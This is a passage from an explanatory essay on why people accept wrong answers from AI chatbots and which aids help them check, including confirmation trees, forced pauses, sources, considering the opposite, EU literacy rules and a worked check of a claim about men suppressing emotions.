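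This looks at least partly like people becoming more reluctant to accept any figure. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a person who became 10 percentage points more likely to reject each figure, right or wrong, would gain about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy without getting any better at telling right figures from wrong ones. If most of the figures had been right, as they would be with a good system, the same change would have lowered the score.

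The knowledge people needed also depended on the error. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and 77% of those from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions, even though those rules were on the screen the whole time. General knowledge of AI would not have helped much with this last group, but an accountant who specialised in emissions might have caught them at once.

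Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

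| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Followed the chatbot after consulting it | – | 93% | 80% |

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer. If those who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as people without one, its bad advice added about 26 percentage points of error. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

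In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to, at least in the first experiment. In the second, test scores did not predict how often people followed the chatbot, but that analysis seems to combine right and wrong advice, and people who reason well should follow only the right advice. Reasoning ability therefore probably helps. In the third experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 20% to 42%, so many people evidently could have caught more errors than they did. Shaw and Nave did not measure AI literacy.

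Fernandes and colleagues studied how well people judge their own work with AI. They had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and less accurate about how well they had done. According to *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), users in this research trusted a single output without verifying it.

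This suggests that AI-literate people would see less reason to go back and check, though it does not mean that they accepted more wrong answers. If people rate their own AI literacy, as they do on many such scales, general self-confidence could also explain the link, since it would raise both their literacy scores and their estimates of how well they did.

### Errors people would like to be true

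A skilled person has more ways to find fault with a statement, and can use them selectively. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues published in 2017. They tested how good 1,111 Americans were with numbers, then showed them a table like this one from an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse | Share improved |
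|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

People did better without the cream. Participants did not see the last column and had to compare proportions to work this out. Someone answering quickly might conclude that the cream works, because 223 is the biggest number. Participants who were good with numbers got the right answer more often.

The researchers told other participants that the same numbers came from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. They swapped the column headings for some of these participants, so that the right answer suited supporters of gun control in one version and opponents in the other. Among people who were good with numbers, those whose politics matched the right answer were about 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics clashed with it. Among people who were worse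 with numbers, the gap was about 25 points.

In Kahan and colleagues' explanation, people keep looking only when an answer is unwelcome, and those who are good with numbers then find the mistake. Skill would then help mainly against errors that people already want to reject. The explanation resembles Edwards and Smith's account of how people read arguments.

A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues in 2021 found much weaker evidence that numerical skill increases the bias. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The design of the original experiment also makes it hard to tell loyalty to a side from reasonable doubt about a result that clashes with a person's factual beliefs about guns, though either one would lead people to miss errors that fit their views.

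Pennycook and Rand reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019). They had 3,446 people judge true and false news headlines and solve puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. People who did better on the puzzles were better at telling true headlines from false ones, including when the headlines suited their politics. On this view, people believe falsehoods that suit their politics mostly because they don't stop to think, and those who do think scrutinize headlines whichever side they favor.

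Suppose someone believes that men suppress their feelings more than women do. A chatbot confirms it and cites a survey that questioned only men, which can't show a difference between the sexes. A skilled user could discover this in a minute by opening the survey. The two accounts predict different things about whether that user will, and about other answers as well:

| | False answer that fits the belief | False answer that clashes with it | True answer that clashes with it |
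|---|---|---|---|
| Skill serves the belief | Skilled users accept it about as often as others | Skilled users reject it more often | Skilled users find more reasons to reject it |
| Reflection improves judgement | Skilled users reject it more often | Skilled users reject it more often | Skilled users accept it more often |

Both accounts predict that skilled users would do well on false answers they dislike, so an experiment that used only such answers could not distinguish between the accounts.

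The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns how often people accept false answers and the other concerns how much more often they accept the ones they like. Suppose unskilled users accept 60% of false answers they like and 50% of those they dislike, while skilled users accept 45% and 20%. The skilled users accept fewer false answers of both kinds, so their skill protects them, but the gap between the two kinds is 25 points for them and only 10 for unskilled users. Researchers could therefore conclude either that skill protects people or that it makes them more biased, depending on whether they reported only the acceptance rates or only the gap.

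Pennycook and Rand's result may not fully apply to chatbots. False headlines are often implausible, so people can spot them with a moment's thought. A chatbot's wrong answer can be fluent and plausible, in which case a user has to look something up to catch the error. The threshold shift that Gawronski and colleagues measured was unrelated to how well people could tell true from false, so ability may not change the bias much in either direction.

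Most experiments on AI advice can't show whether digital skills protect people because of how they count errors. In the West Point comparison, wrong advice either contradicted a right first answer or confirmed a wrong one. The researchers counted an error only if the person switched answers, so a cadet who misidentified an aircraft and then heard the AI agree was not counted as following bad advice. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, the AI confirmed a mistake in about 23% of the cadets' wrong-advice trials and 48% of the public's. That would make confirmed mistakes more than twice as common as the errors in the published figures.

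Shaw and Nave came closer to testing how people respond to errors that match what they already believe, since their chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first. The link between intelligence scores and rejecting those answers fits Pennycook and Rand's account. However, people have no personal stake in a puzzle about the price of a ball, and the researchers did not record what participants thought before they consulted the chatbot.

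### Knowing more and doing less

People may also know that a claim is false and not correct it. In May 2025, *When knowing more means doing less* surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 about how social media algorithms work and what they would do about misinformation. Those who knew more about the algorithms tended to consider social media content less reliable (r = −0.40). But they were less inclined to correct misinformation, for example by warning others in a comment, sharing counter-evidence or reporting a post (r = −0.23).

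The paper suggests that knowledge of algorithms may lead to "algorithmic cynicism", a feeling that nothing one person does will change what the platform shows. It did not measure cynicism, and the correlation, which comes from a single survey, could have other explanations. People may have tried to correct others, got nowhere, and then learned about algorithms because they were curious why such posts spread. How much people use social media could also affect both knowledge and correction. In the same survey, people who used social media more knew less about its algorithms. If they also comment on and report more posts because they see more of them, knowledge would go with less correction even if it had no effect on correction. To find out whether knowledge causes people to withdraw, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group how the algorithms work and compare its behavior with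 that of an untaught group.

The correlation is also weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation, and it concerns what people say they would do in public. A young woman who distrusts a post, looks up the claim and scrolls on without commenting has protected herself, though not other people who see the post.

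## Which aids to checking work

Shaw and Nave's participants caught more errors when they earned money for accuracy and got immediate feedback. Chatbot users are rarely paid to check the answers they get, and feedback often comes late or never, so designers and teachers have tried other ways to get them to check.

Some of these aids help people tell true statements from false ones, while others only make people less willing to accept any statement, so they reject more true statements as well as more false ones. Trials that use only false statements can't distinguish between these effects, and few trials include a separate analysis of false statements that people agree with.

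### Deciding before seeing the answer

A user can start by writing down an answer before looking at the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite research in which people made better decisions when they committed to an answer before seeing a recommendation. Writing an answer down takes a minute and leaves a record, which is useful because people misremember their earlier views. But it gives little protection against an AI that repeats the user's mistake. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' participants all chose a diagnosis first, and their confidence still rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed.

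The hybrid confirmation tree goes further by keeping the AI's answer away from the person altogether. A person and an AI each decide independently. If they agree, their decision stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer, and that settles it. Suppose each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are unrelated. The tree is then right with probability:

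pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

These terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the second person backs a correct first person against the AI, and where the second person backs a correct AI against the first person. If people are right 62% of the time and the AI 76%, as in the earlier example about advice, the tree is right 74% of the time, much better than one person but slightly worse than always following the AI. If people are instead right 70% of the time, the tree is right 81% of the time, better than either one person or the AI alone.

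*Beyond AI advice* tested the tree on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. The researchers paired up people who had judged the same cases without advice and worked out the decision the tree would have produced. In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than people who received AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 overall).

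This is mostly because people ignore good advice. The table shows the average outcomes when the person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI right, person wrong (21% of all cases) | AI wrong, person right (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person sees the AI's advice | 34% end up right | 80% end up right |
| Second person breaks the tie | 71% end up right | 47% end up right |

Out of 100 cases, the tree gets about 21 of these disagreements right, compared with about 17 or 18 for people with advice, so it corrects for people trusting a good AI too little. But when the AI is wrong, the tree does 11.9 points worse than advice, which makes it a poor defence against a bad AI.

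The tree also does nothing about errors that the person and the AI share. The AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases, and people disagreed with it in only 13 of those. In the other ten, both gave the same wrong answer and the tree accepted it without further checking. On these averages, shared errors make up over 40% of the tree's remaining errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method loses its advantage as human and machine decisions become more alike. This is a serious limitation for stereotypes, since a chatbot may have learned from text by people who hold the same stereotypes as the user.

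The tree needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It therefore takes more human decisions than giving one person advice, but Berger and colleagues calculate that it takes 28% to 44% fewer than a majority vote of three people. A hospital could reserve its most experienced doctors for the disagreements. Someone at home can ask a friend, as long as they don't mention the chatbot's answer first.

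### Making people pause

Designers can also delay the answer or require people to make some effort to get it. This is usually called cognitive forcing, and the best-known test of it is by Buçinca and colleagues. They showed 199 Americans photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, with an explanation, and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

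Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. These three ways of making people pause did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
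| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The pause more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But people given the pause still did far worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the pause must have led to more mistakes when the suggestion was correct. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the published averages imply that people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when a correct suggestion appeared at once, and about 67% of the time after a pause. Combined with how often people followed wrong suggestions, these percentages imply that sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and the threshold for following a suggestion (c) from about −0.5 to −0.2. These rough figures suggest that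 the pause made people somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad and also more reluctant to follow any.

People rated the system as more complex with a pause (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 without one). Buçinca and colleagues also report that the pause helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, but this depends on the measure. For choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, only those who enjoy hard thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong. For choosing the ingredient alone, the two groups' gains were similar, at 21 and 17 points.

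Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody has tested forcing against manipulation in longer chatbot conversations.

The designs in Buçinca and colleagues' original experiment only gave people the time or occasion to think. Someone who already agreed with an answer could easily spend 30 seconds thinking of reasons it was right. Some accounts overstate what the experiment required. For example, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes it as requiring users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong.

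### Labels, explanations and buttons

A label is the easiest aid to add to an answer, and probably the weakest. An AI label made no significant difference to agreement in Serrano and colleagues' experiment, and a warning icon did no better in a 2026 study of health advice.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, asked whether a conversational style makes people trust a chatbot that is wrong, and whether a way to verify its answers helps. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared set and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the chatbot more credible when it was more conversational, even when the answer was absurd.

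Some participants saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which some were required to click and others could ignore. A comparison group had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, as nearly half did when it was optional.

People who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to click when the button was optional, so the compulsory button is the fairer test. The study shows that checking can lead people to doubt false answers, but because every answer was false, a button that made people doubt everything would have done just as well.

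Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. A link to the exact sentence in a study might make checking easy enough, but three plausible paragraphs on how boys grow up would not. The police officers in Selten and colleagues' experiment got short explanations that gave them nothing to check, and their trust did not change significantly.

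Sources look more promising than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources increased people's sensitivity, making them more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. But a source helps only people who look at it with an open mind. In Sharma and colleagues' study, adding links did not reduce participants' preference for articles on their own side.

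### Considering the opposite

After reading an answer, a user can ask whether the same evidence would have seemed good enough if it had pointed the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), using the death penalty studies from the 1979 experiment. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

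People told to be unbiased still preferred the study that supported their side and still reported that their views had grown more extreme. Asking people to consider the opposite largely removed both effects. In a second experiment, where participants chose questions to find out what sort of personality someone had, it also worked better than asking them to be fair. This is probably because people who are told to be fair think they already are, whereas considering the opposite result gives them something specific to do.

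This is the most relevant evidence for anyone worried about confirmation bias, because the researchers knew what the participants believed and compared welcome with unwelcome evidence. The aid takes a few seconds per statement. Leung and Urminsky's searchers benefited from a similar exercise, in which they first imagined how the opposite search term might have changed their minds.

The death penalty studies were invented, however, so there was no correct verdict on them. The experiment shows that people became more even-handed, but not that they became more accurate. Take the person from the earlier example who accepts 50% of the false statements they agree with and 16% of the false ones they disagree with. If they replaced their two thresholds with one halfway between them, they would accept about 31% of each. They would believe fewer welcome falsehoods but more unwelcome ones, and their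 sensitivity would stay the same. They would also accept 69% of unwelcome truths instead of 50%, which would help someone trying to learn.

### Lessons and warnings

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 3,208 Americans talked to a language model instructed to shift their political views. Some participants saw a short warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) but did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI in general.

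A warning that makes people harder to persuade could also make them resist true claims. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a standard model moved people about 12 points towards a conspiracy theory or 13 points away from it, depending on its instructions. If a warning halved both effects, it would prevent about six points of harm but also lose about six points of correction. It is an open question whether a warning would reduce both effects equally. A good test would have the model argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others, and compare how much the warning reduced persuasion in each group.

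Trials with pictures have done more to separate skill at telling real from fake from general suspicion. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a brief lesson from experts on the visual traces that AI leaves made analysts more accurate about real images, so they had not simply become more suspicious. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that a few tips on specific visual flaws improved people's judgement without making them doubt authentic pictures. It contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which repeated training led people to call more images fake.

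The deepfake study left headlines and prior beliefs out of its design to measure only how well people judged pictures, so its result provides little evidence about confirmation bias. Readers also usually have to look elsewhere to check a false sentence about men and women, because the sentence itself contains no clue comparable to an odd-looking hand in a picture.

General lessons in checking news are closer to what such a reader needs. The study of analysts describes an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which found that the tips improved Americans' ability to tell true news from false by 26.5%. The improvement did not last, and the tips did not help people who rarely used social media.

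Schools have begun to teach habits for using AI as well as facts about it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a chatbot in a science task, at least in the short term. It argues that pupils may know how to question an explanation but still not do so when a chatbot sounds fluent and confident. It recommends judging such lessons by what pupils do as well as what they report. This is good advice because self-rated skills match test scores poorly.

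### What EU law requires

Employers in the European Union have had a legal duty concerning AI literacy since Article 4 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI talent skills and literacy*, organisations that provide or use AI systems had to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. They must consider these operators' knowledge and experience, and where and on whom the system will be used, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy. The regulation's stated reasons are that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden, especially for smaller firms. The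 change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that the law does not require a standard course, certificate or AI officer. It recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy could breach an organisation's duty of care if someone is harmed.

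A company can comply with Article 4 without finding out whether its training helps staff catch errors. It could find out cheaply by giving staff 20 correct and 20 incorrect outputs from the system they use, before and after the course, and counting how many of each they accept. Article 4 also doesn't directly help people who use a chatbot at home, since it covers people who work for an organisation.

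### Which aids have faced agreeable errors

The table shows each aid's effects separately for false and true output. The last column shows whether researchers compared output that matched people's beliefs with output that didn't.

| Aid | False output | True output | Compared congruent and incongruent output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Worse results than with AI advice | Better results than with AI advice | No, and it accepts whatever the person and the AI agree on |
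| Forced pause | Less acceptance | Slightly less acceptance | No |
| Explanations | Often more trust | More trust | Yes, with police officers, and found no significant effect |
| Sources | Less acceptance | More acceptance | Not in the research cited above |
| Verification button | Less trust among people who click | Not tested | Not reported |
| Warning about persuasion | Less change of belief, without separating false claims from true | The same | Not reported |
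| Training on images | Better detection | No extra doubt | No |
| Considering the opposite | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, and it made ratings more even |

Of the aids in the table, sources and image training have the best evidence for raising sensitivity, and considering the opposite has the best evidence for reducing bias. None has good evidence for both. A user can combine considering the opposite with opening sources. It is reasonable to expect the two to help each other, but that is a guess until someone tests it.

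### Checking "men suppress their feelings"

The autocomplete suggestion about men is a good example for trying these aids together. Checking it fully takes much longer than reading it, so this is worthwhile only when something depends on the answer.

The user first restates the suggestion as two measurable claims. The weak claim is that men score higher than women, on average, on a questionnaire about hiding emotions. The strong claim is that the difference is about half a standard deviation. Before searching, the user writes down a probability of 80% for the weak claim and 50% for the strong one. Samples in which women score as high as men would count against the weak claim, and large samples with differences well below half a standard deviation would count against the strong one.

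"Expressive suppression" is psychologists' term for deliberately holding back the outward signs of an emotion, so a neutral search term is "sex differences in expressive suppression". Suppose the top result is *The effects of sexual shame, emotion regulation and gender on sexual desire*, a study of 151 women and 67 men. The men averaged 16.16 on the suppression scale and the women 13.38, a difference of about 0.73 standard deviations.

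A hurried user would stop here, having found a published study that reports a large difference and confirms their belief. Considering the opposite shows the problem. If the study had found no difference in sexual desire between men and women, the same user would probably have called its sample of 218 people small and kept looking.

The next step is to find a review that combines many studies. Mendia, Zumeta and colleagues, in *Gender differences in alexithymia*, combined 120 studies with 88,721 people and found a small gender difference, of 0.22 standard deviations. But alexithymia is difficulty in identifying and communicating feelings, and a man who hides his sadness may know exactly what he feels. The review is a useful hint about the likely size of the difference and no more, so the user also needs studies of suppression itself:

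- In *The Emotion Regulation Questionnaire*, a Chilean study, men scored higher by about 0.27 standard deviations.
- In *The Polish version of the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire-Short Form (ERQ-S)*, men scored higher by about 0.20.
- In *The clinical significance of cognitive reappraisal and expressive suppression*, also from Poland, men reported more suppression of negative emotions (0.36) and positive ones (0.40).
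- Oleas, Chicaiza-Briones and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing sex differences in emotion regulation*, found no difference at all among students in Ecuador. Both sexes averaged 4.33 out of 7.

To revise the 50%, the user can compare two possibilities, that the average difference across populations is 0.5 or that it is 0.25. If the true difference also varies between populations, with a standard deviation of 0.15, then a result d with standard error s favours 0.5 over 0.25 by this ratio:

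exp[0.25 × (d − 0.375) / (s² + 0.15²)]

Results above 0.375, the halfway point, support the larger difference, and precise results count for more. The first study gives a likelihood ratio of about 7, which raises the user's confidence in the larger difference from 50% to 88%.

| Evidence, in the order the user finds it | Difference | Confidence in 0.5 rather than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before searching | – | 50% |
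| 218 people in the study of sexual desire **(the hurried user stops)** | 0.73 | 88% |
| 1,537 Chilean adults | 0.27 | 72% |
| About 570 Polish adults | 0.20 | 37% |
| Second Polish sample | 0.36 and 0.40 | about 38% |
| 201 Ecuadorian students | 0.00 | 7% |

A different order would give the same final figure. The 7% depends on the assumed spread of 0.15 and on which studies the user found, so the calculation supports no conclusion stronger than "probably not half a standard deviation."

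For the weak version, using the same method to compare a difference of 0.25 with no difference raises the user's confidence from 80% to over 99%. That is too confident, and about 90% seems more sensible, because these studies all rely on self-reports. In *Emotion Regulation Flexibility*, men reported more suppression than women on rating scales, but not when they wrote freely about what they would do. Some men may rate themselves as reserved because they think men are. The difference may also depend on the emotion. In *The Rocky Road from Experience to Expression of Emotions*, a study of reactions to sexism, women showed a larger gap than men between what they felt and what they expressed, although they also reacted more strongly to begin with.

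The user can now replace the sentence in the search box with a better one: men in several countries report hiding their feelings slightly more than women do, by perhaps a quarter of a standard deviation. By the same calculation as before, a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman about 57% of the time, rather than the 70% someone would have estimated from the first study alone.
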